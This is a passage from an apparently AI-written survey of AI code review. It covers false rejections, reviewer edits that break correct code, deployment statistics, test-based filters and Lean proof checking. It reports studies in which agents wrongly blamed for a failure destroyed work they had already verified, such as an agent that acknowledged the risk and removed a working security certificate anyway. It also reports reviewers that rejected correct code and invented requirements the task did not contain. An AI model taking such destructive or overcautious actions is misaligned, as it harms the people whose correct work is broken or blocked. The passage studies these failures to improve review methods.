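Suppose that catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10, and the distraction and lost trust from a false alarm are equivalent to losing another 10. A comment with an 80% chance of being correct then saves 48 − 10 − 2 = 36 minutes on average. One with a 20% chance saves 12 − 10 − 8 = −6 minutes, a net loss, so the AI reviewer should withhold it. The break-even point is about a 29% chance of being correct. Withholding 100 comments that each have a 20% chance saves the team 600 minutes on average but leaves about 20 real bugs unreported.

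The right threshold therefore depends on how much harm a bug could do, so no single threshold suits every code change. If a bug could cause an outage that takes ten hours to repair, the break-even point in this example falls to about 3%, and the reviewer should report even unlikely bugs. Trębacz and colleagues let teams adjust the threshold through written instructions, which can tell the reviewer to report only the most critical problems, everything it finds, or something in between.

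Anthropic's documentation describes a similar choice in its review tools. At low effort, a review reports only the findings the model is most confident in. Higher settings broaden the coverage but allow more false alarms. Teams using the automatic service can also require evidence, such as a specific file and line for any claim about how the code behaves.

Better information can improve both precision and recall. Many earlier tools gave the model only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole project and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training specifically for review improved the results further.

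Without such help, the trade-off is harder to avoid. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the benchmark described above, found that reviewers designed to look for every hidden problem could produce many false findings.

Ranking the comments eases the conflict somewhat. Yang and colleagues asked models to report more findings and put the most serious first. The share of bugs that GPT-5.6 Sol found in its top five comments rose from 65.6% to 71.3% for bugs caught before merging, and from 49.0% to 54.0% for bugs found later. A developer with little time can stop after the first few comments. But the experiment did not measure how many of the additional comments were wrong, which also makes it harder to compare models. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the earlier-caught bugs within five comments, compared with 59.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, but within the first comment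 it found 48.3%, compared with 45.4%. Opus 5 also wrote almost three times as many comments, so much of its advantage on those bugs came from reporting more.

### What companies report from deployment

OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex has written by itself, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code. On pull requests written by people, 53% of the reviewer's comments lead to a change. Multiplying 36% by 46% doesn't give the share of Codex's pull requests that the reviewer improves, because the first is a share of pull requests and the second is a share of comments. The figures also don't show why the reviewer made no comment on the other 64% of Codex's pull requests. Some had no bugs, but in others the reviewer may have missed a bug or left out a possible one because it was too uncertain to report.

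Trębacz and colleagues tested recall only on problems that an earlier version of the reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The test therefore can't include bugs that both versions miss. Even with little compute, the new reviewer found a large share of the problems, and it consistently found more in human-written code than in code by Codex. The team also reports that fewer merged changes later needed a bug fix. That would be more direct evidence that fewer errors escape review, but the team gives no figures. It warns that developers may come to treat a review without comments as a guarantee.

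Anthropic reports that the share of its pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced Code Review, which it runs on nearly every pull request. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. Code Review finds problems in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 problems, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines.

The share of changes that get a substantive comment rose from 16% to 54%, but this doesn't measure how many more bugs Anthropic catches, since a comment can be substantive without identifying a bug. The code under review may have changed too, as Anthropic's engineers were each producing three times as much of it as a year earlier.

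### Why useful comments say nothing about missed bugs

The share of comments that developers accept roughly measures a reviewer's precision, but it leaves out missed bugs because they produce no comments. For example, a reviewer that makes 10 comments on code with 100 bugs, 9 of which identify real bugs, would have a 90% acceptance rate but miss 91 bugs. A reviewer that makes 120 comments on the same code, 60 of which identify real bugs, would have a 50% acceptance rate but miss only 40.

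An AI reviewer can make mostly useful comments and still miss most bugs. In Pereira and colleagues' tests, model judges rated 78.0% of Google's Gemini Code Assist comments as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 found about the same share of bugs, 33.7% and 33.0%, although the share of useful comments was 17 points lower for GPT-5-mini. Someone choosing a reviewer by the usefulness of its comments would have picked Gemini over a tool that found four times as many bugs.

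Acceptance rates still indicate how much of developers' time a reviewer wastes. The largest independent study of them, *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026), examined how developers in 239 open-source projects answered 31,073 comments from CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%.

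| Reason for rejection | Share of rejected comments |
|---|---|
| The problem did not exist | 43.3% |
| The developer had chosen the simpler design on purpose | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred another style | 18.3% |
| The suggestion was outside the purpose of the change | 10.0% |
| Someone had already dealt with the problem | 4.7% |

About a quarter of the answered comments described a problem that, according to the developer, did not exist. In one, CodeRabbit warned that a page might keep loading results forever, and the developer explained that the server controlled when loading stopped. Developers rejected other comments because the advice was sound in general but unwanted at the time, such as a suggestion to add error handling to a prototype.

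These percentages probably don't represent all of CodeRabbit's comments. Lin and colleagues could classify a comment only if a developer had replied to it, and 91% of the comments in these projects received no reply. Developers who agree with a comment may fix the code without replying, and those who find it worthless may ignore it, so the direction of the bias is unclear. A model classified nearly all of the replies, and its labels agreed substantially but not perfectly with the researchers' own. The data end in September 2025, and acceptance had been rising by about half a percentage point a month. The results can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46%, because OpenAI counted changes to the code and Lin and colleagues counted replies.

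Developers can also dismiss a valid warning, in which case the study records a rejected comment and the bug remains in the code.

To estimate how many bugs AI reviewers miss in real use, a company has to start from known bugs. Datadog, which makes monitoring software for computer systems, used code changes that had contributed to past incidents. According to OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026), the company ran Codex on each change as if it were new, then asked the engineers responsible for the incident whether the comments would have made a difference. They said yes in more than 10 cases, about 22% of those examined.

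All of these changes had passed the original code review, so helping with even 22% of the incidents would be useful. Codex would have been no help in more than three quarters of them, some of which may have had causes that nobody could have seen in the code. But the engineers already knew what had gone wrong, which makes a vague warning look more valuable than it would have at the time. OpenAI published the result to promote its product, and the test did not count false alarms on harmless changes.

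## When does an audit damage work that was already correct?

An audit usually damages correct work in two steps. The reviewer rejects something that was right, and then the reviewer or the drafter makes an edit that breaks it. A false rejection alone wastes only the time spent checking it, and a needless edit does no harm if the new version works as well as the old one. The damage therefore depends on the rates of both steps, *f* and *h* in the formula from the first section.

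Asking for a review may itself make false rejections more likely. AI models tend to treat the premise of a request as true, so a model told to find and fix a fault may act as if one exists. Farrag suggests this as one possible reason reviewers edit correct code.

### More detailed instructions led to more rejections

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested whether asking for more than a verdict makes a reviewer more reliable. They gave 737 pairs of short Python programs, each pair containing one correct and one buggy program, to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models could not run the code. The simplest prompt asked only whether the program met its written requirement. A second also asked for an explanation, and the fullest asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

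On average, the models rejected 41.9% of the correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 60.7% when they also had to explain and fix. The average share of incorrect programs they accepted fell from 11.5% to 7.9%, so asking for an explanation and a fix mostly made the models stricter rather than better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. GPT-4o changed the most. On MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, it rejected 36% of correct programs when it gave only a verdict, 74% when it added an explanation, and 88% when it also had to supply a fix. Mistral Small was an exception, rejecting fewer correct programs when it added only an explanation to its verdict and more when it also had to supply a fix.

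The models gave their verdict before the explanation. Unless a model reasoned privately first, writing the explanation can't have affected its verdict, so the instructions themselves probably made it more likely to reject.

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code. In 48% of them, the reviewer claimed there was a logic error, often without giving an example of the program failing. In another 14% the reviewer added a requirement that wasn't in the task, in 13% it claimed a boundary error, such as "less than" where the code needed "at most", and in 12% it misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

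### Many of the false alarms were real defects

Farrag repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six current models from different companies, and also checked the programs labelled correct, many of which were faulty. The released code for MBPP defined tests but never called them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. The 533 MBPP pairs covered only 91 different exercises, so one bad label could count against a reviewer several times. Eight faulty programs labelled correct appeared 46 times in total.

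More than half of the distinct buggy programs in MBPP did not compile, mostly because of wrong indentation, which reviewers were told in the prompt to ignore. Once Farrag restored the indentation, 28 of them matched an apparently correct program. A reviewer who followed the instructions and accepted one of these 28 would have been scored as missing a bug.

Farrag removed duplicates and programs whose labels disagreed with stronger tests, and added Java programs. The resulting set had 1,036 programs, 424 of them labelled correct. Farrag then examined the 135 "correct" programs that at least one reviewer had rejected under the fullest prompt. Of these, 77 had real defects. Many of the Java programs, for instance, failed when a number grew too large for its type or when a remainder was negative. Another 23 had no defects that Farrag could find, and most of the rest had ambiguous requirements.

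The table shows how the false rejection rate depends on the models and the labels.

| Study and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag, after the label audit | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag, after checking disputed programs | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The first two rows use the same labels, so bad labels can't explain the gap between the studies. Newer models are the most likely reason, although Farrag also used different settings. Within the replication, corrected labels account for most of the fall from 20.3% to 5.9%. The fullest prompt raised the false rejection rate in every row, by 36% to 59% of the starting rate.

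The rates in the last row may be slightly too low. Farrag searched for defects mainly in programs that reviewers had rejected, so some accepted programs counted as correct may be faulty. Some defects appear only at the limits of what a number type can hold. If programs with only this kind of defect count as correct, the rates become 5.0% and 8.7%.

Asking for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict raised more false alarms but caught hardly any more bugs. Reviewers accepted 0.8% of buggy programs with this longer prompt and 1.0% when asked for a verdict alone. The benefit was that developers received an explanation and a fix. According to AI judges, 99.5% of the explanations for correctly rejected programs identified the planted bug. The longer prompt also caused fewer false alarms with stronger models. On the audited labels, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs under this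 prompt, compared with 18.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

### What the edits did to the programs

Farrag also ran the reviewers' proposed fixes. When reviewers correctly rejected a buggy program, their fix passed the tests in 93.1% of 3,643 reviews, or 85.1% on the two strongest test sets. When they rejected a program labelled correct, 335 of their 406 edits still passed, 50 failed the tests and 21 did not run, so 17.5% did damage. The 21 edits that did not run had changed a function's name or return type or imported an unavailable package, and anyone would discover these errors on the first run.

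Excluding programs later shown to be defective raises the damage rate to 28.9% (35 of 121 edits). This is the better estimate for code that is actually correct, but it comes from only 57 programs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%.

Suppose a team applied every edit automatically to 100 programs, ten of them buggy. At Farrag's rates, the audit would repair about nine of the buggy programs, reject about five correct ones and break one or two of those. This is a clear gain, and by the break-even formula it would disappear only if the share of faulty drafts fell to about 2%. But Farrag's bugs were planted in short programs, and reviewers find and repair such bugs unusually well, so the break-even point is probably higher for ordinary code.

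### When the reviewer rewrites the code

In some audits, the reviewer returns a finished version instead of a separate verdict. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, could not run anything, and returned a final program. Its instructions were to return the draft unchanged if it was correct.

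| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before | Passed after | Rescues | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

No audited combination beat Claude working alone. Claude left only ten faulty drafts to fix, which explains why reviewing its work gained so little, but not why GPT-5.5's reviews made it worse. GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's 106 passing drafts (12%) and 6 of its own 83 (7%), though the numbers are too small to tell whether it really breaks its own drafts less often.

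Xiang and colleagues read a selection of the changes. In one harmful edit, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for finding the median of a moving window with one that failed. In another, it deleted a check that protected an edge case. The helpful edits tended to repair one detail and keep the rest of the draft. Xiang and colleagues didn't count how often each kind of edit occurred, so this pattern is an impression. In at least one helpful edit, the reviewer didn't correct the logic and only removed formatting marks that had kept the scoring program from reading the code.

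Other experiments suggest that the main danger is editing code without running it. *Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) compared two kinds of revision on identical drafts, using seven models and three sets of Python problems. Self-Refine, in which the model relies on its own criticism, lowered accuracy in 16 of the 21 combinations, by up to 8.1 points. Self-Debug, which shows the model what happens when the program runs, raised accuracy in 16 combinations, lowered it in none, and rarely damaged a correct draft. Farrag cites a similar finding from Kim's *Understanding Regression in Code Self-Refinement* (2026), that self-refinement without running the code can break programs that already pass their tests.

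The risk may grow when a model receives repeated, open-ended requests to improve its code. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) put code through 40 rounds of such requests and found 37.6% more critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, reports that the experiment used GPT-4o and began with ten secure programs. The review cautions that studies of this kind cover few models and programs.

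### Agents that undo work they had verified

An agent can do more damage than a reviewer of short programs, because it acts directly on files and services. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested what agents do when their finished work is wrongly blamed for a problem. Each of the 365 tasks began with work that had passed a check. The agent had either just completed the work or taken it over with records explaining why it was right. A message or a file then blamed the work for some later problem without suggesting a fix. The agent couldn't reach the systems that held the facts needed to settle the matter, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

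In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error. No replacement certificate existed, and removing the current one would cut off secure connections to the site. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged this and removed the certificate anyway. Three other models kept it and asked the provider to check.

Across 14 models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the share of runs that ended in damage ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. It was 19.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Weaker models usually accepted the blame and then made the change. Stronger ones often cited the evidence in the work's favour and then damaged it anyway, as Claude Opus 5 did in more than half of its damaging runs. Models cited evidence and held firm 7 points less often when they had just done the work themselves. But average damage was slightly lower on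 that work, so it isn't clear that having just verified something makes an agent more likely to damage it.

These accusations were all false and hard to check, so the test was harsher than an ordinary audit. But a true complaint can also cause damage if it is vague. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents were told only that their work had failed verification. They repaired a third to a half of the failures in one round, but their regression rate rose by 3 to 9 points.

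An audit's tests can sometimes do damage before anyone edits the work. *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026) reports that keyboard and reboot tests disturbed a working desktop, which an agent then had to restore. Running such tests on a copy would avoid this.

### Instructions that leave room for finding nothing

The simplest countermeasure is to reword the review prompt. In Huang and colleagues' mathematics experiment, accuracy fell more when the prompt asked for "any serious problems" than when it asked the model to verify its answer, and Tao and colleagues' neutral prompt led to far fewer changes. Neither wording produced a gain, though. For code, Farrag's results support asking only for a verdict when nobody will read the explanation, because that prompt caught nearly as many bugs with fewer false alarms. A team that wants explanations could request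 them only after a rejection, but Farrag notes that this two-step version is untested. Asking for the reason before the verdict may also help, since Mahmud's reviewers were more accurate in that order.

Allowing a reviewer to report nothing doesn't seem to be enough to protect correct work. Xiang and colleagues let reviewers return the draft unchanged, but GPT-5.5 still broke 13 working programs. The prompt also told the reviewer to look for bugs and inefficiencies and always write out a final program, which may have outweighed the permission. Xiang and colleagues propose, but did not test, having the reviewer first decide whether to intervene, and keep the draft's structure when in doubt. None of these experiments ran the same prompt with and without the permission, so its separate effect is unknown.

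A second review corrects some false rejections. When Farrag had reviewers rejudge correct programs they had rejected, the reviewers reversed 28 of 167 rejections. Most false rejections are therefore not random mistakes that another try would fix.

### Requiring a failing example before any edit

Jin and Chen recommend asking any reviewer who claims that code is wrong to name an input on which it fails and the part of the requirement it violates. Farrag's results suggest that many objections would meet this standard. In 39 programs, defects emerged only in the final check of rejected code, and a reviewer had already named the defect in 29 of them.

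In a separate trial, Farrag let OpenAI's Codex agent run code while reviewing 300 programs. The agent caught all 157 buggy programs but also rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct (18%). It ran commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of those it ran only its own rewritten version, which can't show whether the original failed. A reviewer that runs the original also needs a test with the correct expected answer, because a model can misread the requirement and write a test that fails good code.

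Supplying ready-made examples had little effect. Farrag showed the six reviewers the results of running each program on the examples in its requirement, which lowered the false rejection rate by 1.5 points. With the disputed labels corrected, the change was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The rate rose by 2.4 points for Claude Opus 5.5. Reviewers often object to how a program handles inputs that the examples don't cover, such as very large numbers or unusual characters, so a program that passes the examples may still have the problem they describe.

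Mao and colleagues tested a broader rule that required new, checkable evidence before an agent could delete, roll back or reverse verified work. Across two models and four agent programs, the share of runs with damage fell from 41.9% to 13.2%. Enforcing the rule with a software gate, which blocked destructive actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed again, reduced the share to 11.9%. A gate that switched on only when the agent seemed to be giving in reduced it to 10.8%. Every accusation in the test was false, so an agent that refused all changes would have scored perfectly, and the experiment can't show how many necessary repairs these rules would block.

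### Keeping the original unless the revision does better

A team can also let the reviewer propose any change, then run both versions before accepting it. Jin and Chen's "fix-guided filter" does this to decide whether a rejection should stand. It runs the original and the proposed fix on the available tests and on extra inputs written by a model.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Both pass and give the same outputs | Reverse the rejection, because the fix changed nothing |
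| The original passes and the fix fails | Reverse the rejection |
| The original fails and the fix passes | Keep the rejection |
| Both fail | Use only the original tests and ask the reviewer again, up to twice; if still unresolved, keep the rejection |

In Jin and Chen's experiment, the filter cut the average false rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on one benchmark and by more than half on the other two, including MBPP, where the tests never ran. In Farrag's replication, it reversed 62 of 195 false rejections and lowered the false rejection rate on Python programs from 12.5% to 8.6%. It worked equally well with only the examples in the requirement, which a real reviewer would have.

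The filter reversed fewer rejections in the replication partly because many of those rejections were justified. In 82 of the 195 cases, the fix and the "correct" program gave different outputs on some generated input. When Farrag checked these inputs against the written requirement, the requirement supported the fix in 57 cases and the original program in two.

The filter's weak point is its rule for failed fixes, because a reviewer can find a real bug and then repair it badly. In Farrag's test, the filter accepted 11 buggy programs that had been correctly rejected. A safer way to use the same comparison is to discard the bad fix, keep the original file and leave the objection open for someone to check.

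Indirect evidence also supports stopping once the work passes. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) found that small models which revised code after running it needed to stop early to avoid regressions. But tests can raise false alarms. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), agents' own checks did not give a clean result for about 10% of correct solutions. A revision can also pass every test while making something else worse, such as the security of the programs in the experiment by Shukla, Joshi and Syed.

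## How much do tests, sources and formal proofs add to an audit?

Many of the reviewers described so far had only the draft and their own judgement. Outside evidence, such as a test result or a source document, can settle a question without that judgement, and a failed check often shows where the fault is. In Farrag's experiment, Claude Haiku reviewed a function meant to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Haiku worked through the input (35, 21) and showed that the function calls itself with (14, 21) repeatedly and never finishes. Anyone can confirm this by running the function, and the repeated pair shows which line is faulty. Haiku's repaired version returned the right answer, 7.

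Evidence helps only if it bears on the point in dispute. A test of one input doesn't show what happens with another, and a source may not mention the fact in question.

### Giving reviewers the official test results

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, had six older or smaller models review code changes that GPT-5.4 had submitted for real software issues. The official hidden tests showed that 101 of the 154 submissions were defective. In 76 of those, GPT-5.4 had left out something the task required, such as a check or a branch of the program.

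Omissions are hard to spot in a patch because it shows only what the agent changed. Given the patch alone, the smallest reviewer, Llama 3.1 8B, accepted all nine omissions in a first set of tasks. Even with the full record of the agent's work, one of the larger reviewers caught only 17% of omissions.

Guo and colleagues then tried two other kinds of evidence. One was an organized but unchecked summary of the changed code, the requirements and possible gaps. The other added the official test results. The table shows the shares of defective and acceptable submissions that each reviewer rejected, in that order, for 122 submissions that the researchers had set aside while designing the experiment.

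| Reviewer | Unchecked summary | With official test results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% / 75% | 98% / 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69% / 66% | 96% / 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% / 44% | 91% / 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51% / 41% | 100% / 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% / 19% | 90% / 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% / 62% | 100% / 0% |

With the unchecked summary, the reviewers could barely tell good submissions from bad ones, and two of them rejected acceptable work slightly more often than defective work. The test results made five of the six reviewers, including the smallest, far more accurate.

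Guo and colleagues point out that the second column is an upper limit, because the same tests determined which submissions counted as defective. A reviewer that simply copied the test results would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore measures whether reviewers use decisive evidence when they have it, and some didn't. Qwen 2.5 72B still rejected nearly half of the acceptable submissions. Only it and Qwen 2.5 32B were also given unchecked warnings about possible gaps, which may have distracted them.

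Smaller models sometimes misread test results. Guo and colleagues examined the remaining false rejections in a separate set of correct patches and found that the reviewer had described passing tests as failed. They recommend that software act directly on a clear test result, without asking a small model to interpret it.

Telling an AI reviewer that tests have passed may do little to change its verdict. Farrag cites *How Reliable Is LLM-as-Judge for Patch Correctness Assessment?* (2026), in which Zhan and colleagues told two AI judges that all tests had passed and found no significant effect on their judgments. The judges may have ignored the statement, or they may have had reason to discount it, because a pass is informative only if wrong patches tend to fail, and many wrong patches pass incomplete tests. Farrag's reviewers likewise changed few verdicts when they saw how a program performed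 on the handful of examples in its requirement.

### Tests that a model writes itself

A model reviewing new code rarely has a complete set of official tests, so it often has to write its own. It reads the request, chooses an input, works out what the program should return, runs the program and compares the output with the expected result. The weak step is working out the expected result, because a model that misunderstood the request when it wrote the program can repeat the mistake in the test, and the program then passes.

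In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, an agent had to make `isnull`, a database filter in the Django web framework, reject any value except true or false. The agent added a check that the value was either `True` or `False`, and wrote a test for it. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the check let 1 through and the official test failed. Presumably the agent had not thought of that case, so its own test did not cover it.

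People make the same mistake when they write tests. One exercise in MBPP, the set of basic programming problems, asks for the smallest natural number whose factorial is divisible by a given number. Its example gives 4 for an input of 5, but the factorial of 4 is 24, which is not divisible by 5. The reference program was also wrong, but it passed Farrag's first audit of the answer key because it agreed with the tests. Farrag found the error only by going back to the written requirement.

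Even the requirement may be open to interpretation. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework* (2025), developers who assessed patches independently often disagreed about which were valid, with agreement of 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose substantially when they all worked from the same list of what the fix had to do. Agreeing on such a list before anyone writes the tests might also prevent some misunderstandings in model-written tests.

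Guo and colleagues tested how far automatic checks could replace the official tests. Their procedure had four stages:

1. Reject the submission if it changes no code.
2. Reject it if the patch causes an error that software can detect without running the program.
3. Have a model write a test, and keep the test only if the old code fails it because the requested behaviour is missing. Then run it on the new code, and accept or reject the patch according to the result.
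4. Send any undecided case to Llama 3.1 8B, which may answer "uncertain".

The second stage counts only errors that the patch caused. In development, an unrelated error had led the reviewer to reject four of five correct patches. The third stage requires the old code to fail the test, because a test that passes both before and after the change can't show that the change did what someone asked for.

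On 121 submissions, the procedure rejected 76% of the defective ones but also 66% of the acceptable ones. The first three stages settled only 36 cases. The other 85 went to the reviewer, which made 19 of the 21 false rejections.

Patches that failed a model-written test were defective 82% of the time, while those that passed were correct only 30% of the time. Guo and colleagues conclude that a failure can support a rejection, but that one passing test can't establish that a patch is correct. The evidence that a failure supports rejection is thin. About 70% of the submissions that changed any code were defective anyway, so a failure raised the chance of a defect only modestly, and a pass told reviewers almost nothing. The tests also settled only about 20 cases.

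Poor tests were the main obstacle. Some were stricter than the task required, and others checked too little. Guo and colleagues reran 18 failed tests in more faithful copies of the projects' software environments, but this produced no further decisions because the tests themselves were faulty.

Reading code is still useful when a reviewer can also run it. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) cites research in which reviewers that ran code and reviewers that only read it had complementary strengths and worked best together. A reader may notice an input that no test covers, but may also misjudge behaviour that a test run would expose.

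### Checking claims against sources

For factual writing, a source document can serve as a test. The reviewer splits the draft into separate claims, finds a document that could settle each one, and checks the claim against it. For example, the sentence "The company opened a factory in Leeds in 2019 with 400 employees" makes separate claims about the place, the year and the number of employees. If the company's annual report confirms the first two but lists 340 employees, only that number has to change.

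When a reviewer checks a claim against a source, the source may support the claim, contradict it or leave it open. A reviewer who treats open claims as contradicted will flag some true claims as errors, and one who treats them as supported will accept some invented claims.

A false claim gets through if any of the three steps fails. If *x* is the share of false claims that the reviewer extracts, *s* the share of those for which it finds a decisive source, and *c* the share of those that it then judges correctly, the result is:

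**share of false claims caught = x·s·c**

If the audit's three steps have hypothetical success rates of 90%, 80% and 85%, it catches about 61 of 100 false claims, even though no single step looks weak. A better model may be more accurate at comparing a claim with its source, but it can't check the claim against a document that nobody retrieved.

In the speech-transcript experiment described earlier, the models altered far fewer error-free transcripts when they could hear the recording, which suggests that a source can help a reviewer avoid unnecessary changes. Transcripts are an easy case, though, because the recording is complete and always available, while the reviewer of a research report first has to find the right documents.

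Citations need two checks: whether the cited work exists with the stated title, authors and date, and whether it supports the claim. A library catalogue or the publisher's page can usually settle the first, though a failed search is weaker evidence because the catalogue may be incomplete. For the second, the reviewer has to read the relevant passage. Microsoft's Critique confirms that every key claim has a citation, but that doesn't complete either check. The reviewer may also need a narrow assignment. A general review missed the false author names in Song's references, and a session with a narrower assignment later found them.

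Checking a draft against its source can't catch errors in the source itself. If a newspaper misreports a figure and the draft repeats it, the two will match. A second source helps only if it is independent of the first, so two articles based on the same press release count as one source.

This method also misses omissions, which every system in Litvak's study failed on, because the reviewer can't extract a claim that isn't in the draft. To find omissions, the reviewer has to start from the request or the sources, list what a complete document would contain, and look for each item in the draft.

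Guo and colleagues' results on code suggest that giving reviewers a list of what is missing can help a great deal if the list is accurate. They removed one necessary piece of logic from each of 15 correct patches. When they told the reviewers what was missing, GPT-4.1's detection rate rose from 53% to 100% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 7% to 100%. But the researchers knew what they had removed. When a model had to suggest the missing pieces itself and nobody checked its suggestions, it raised many false alarms.

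### What the Lean proof checker verifies

In mathematics, outside evidence can cover every step of an argument. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI model writes both the statement of a theorem and its proof. A program called the kernel then checks that each step of the proof follows from the axioms and established results, regardless of how persuasive the argument sounds.

The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers if *n* is at least 3. His example defines *a*, *b* and *c* as natural numbers, and Lean accepts the definition. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

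Here the mistake would be discovered when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake can also make a theorem too easy to prove. If the author accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, so Lean would accept a valid proof that has no bearing on Fermat's problem.

Checking the statement of a formal proof can be a large task. One AI-written formal proof depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. It proves the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of a kind of algebraic structure. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list.

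A reader also has to compare the formal theorem with what the accompanying paper claims. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 AI-written mathematical results. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and in some cases the code proves only an intermediate result. One paper proves an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Someone who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume that Lean had verified all of it.

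### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and released the proof on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to audit by reading. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that the proof was correct. It worked through four questions that Buzzard had set out eight days before the release.

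**Is the statement right?** The proof uses the definition in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, which experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces it. In ordinary notation it is:

**if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2**

Mathlib writes the excluded even numbers as −2(*n* + 1) for every natural number *n*. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so adding 1 makes the list begin at −2. A person has to check details like this one, which resembles the one that spoiled the Fermat example. The check was manageable here because the definition is a few lines long and was written before the proof.

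**Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same file of raw proof steps.

An author could redefine a familiar term somewhere in the 17 million lines, so that the theorem proved was not the one intended. The communities therefore put the intended statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was identical to that statement.

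Checking whether the proof is valid relies on Lean's kernel, which previously had a bug that affected its reliability. Several other checkers, written in different programming languages, therefore checked the proof too. Two of them have been formally proved to never accept an invalid proof. All of them worked on an exported copy, which any malicious code in the original files could not affect.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks on university servers. He compiled all 175,187 files, and Lean's kernel accepted every one. He also confirmed that the five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, which matters because an author can declare a new axiom, and one that assumed the conclusion would make the proof worthless. An independent kernel checked the roughly 1.5 million declarations on which the theorems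 depend and found no errors. Rubinstein also checked a version of about 76,000 lines that a team at Anthropic posted on November 25, and six kernels accepted it.

Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company behind the proof. This would be a serious weakness if Claude had judged the argument, but the verdicts came from the proof checkers, and other people could run the same checks.

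Even with such tools, someone has to interpret the results. Sutherland found that older versions of two checkers could not process the proof because they did not support one of its constructions. Another checker reached its time limit on five files and accepted them once he raised the limit. None of these results was a rejection, but an automatic rule requiring a pass from every checker would have counted them as failures.

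Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks establish that the theorem is true but don't explain why. Rubinstein has written a 265-page working guide with the help of three AI systems, but it reduces the central argument to 13 hypotheses and proves none of them, so mathematicians don't yet have an account they can follow.

### Good feedback does not guarantee a repair

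Outside evidence mainly helps the reviewer detect errors. In the formula from the first section, it can raise *d*, the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer flags, and lower *f*, the share of correct drafts that the reviewer flags by mistake. Someone still has to repair the draft, and models often fail to do so even with excellent feedback.

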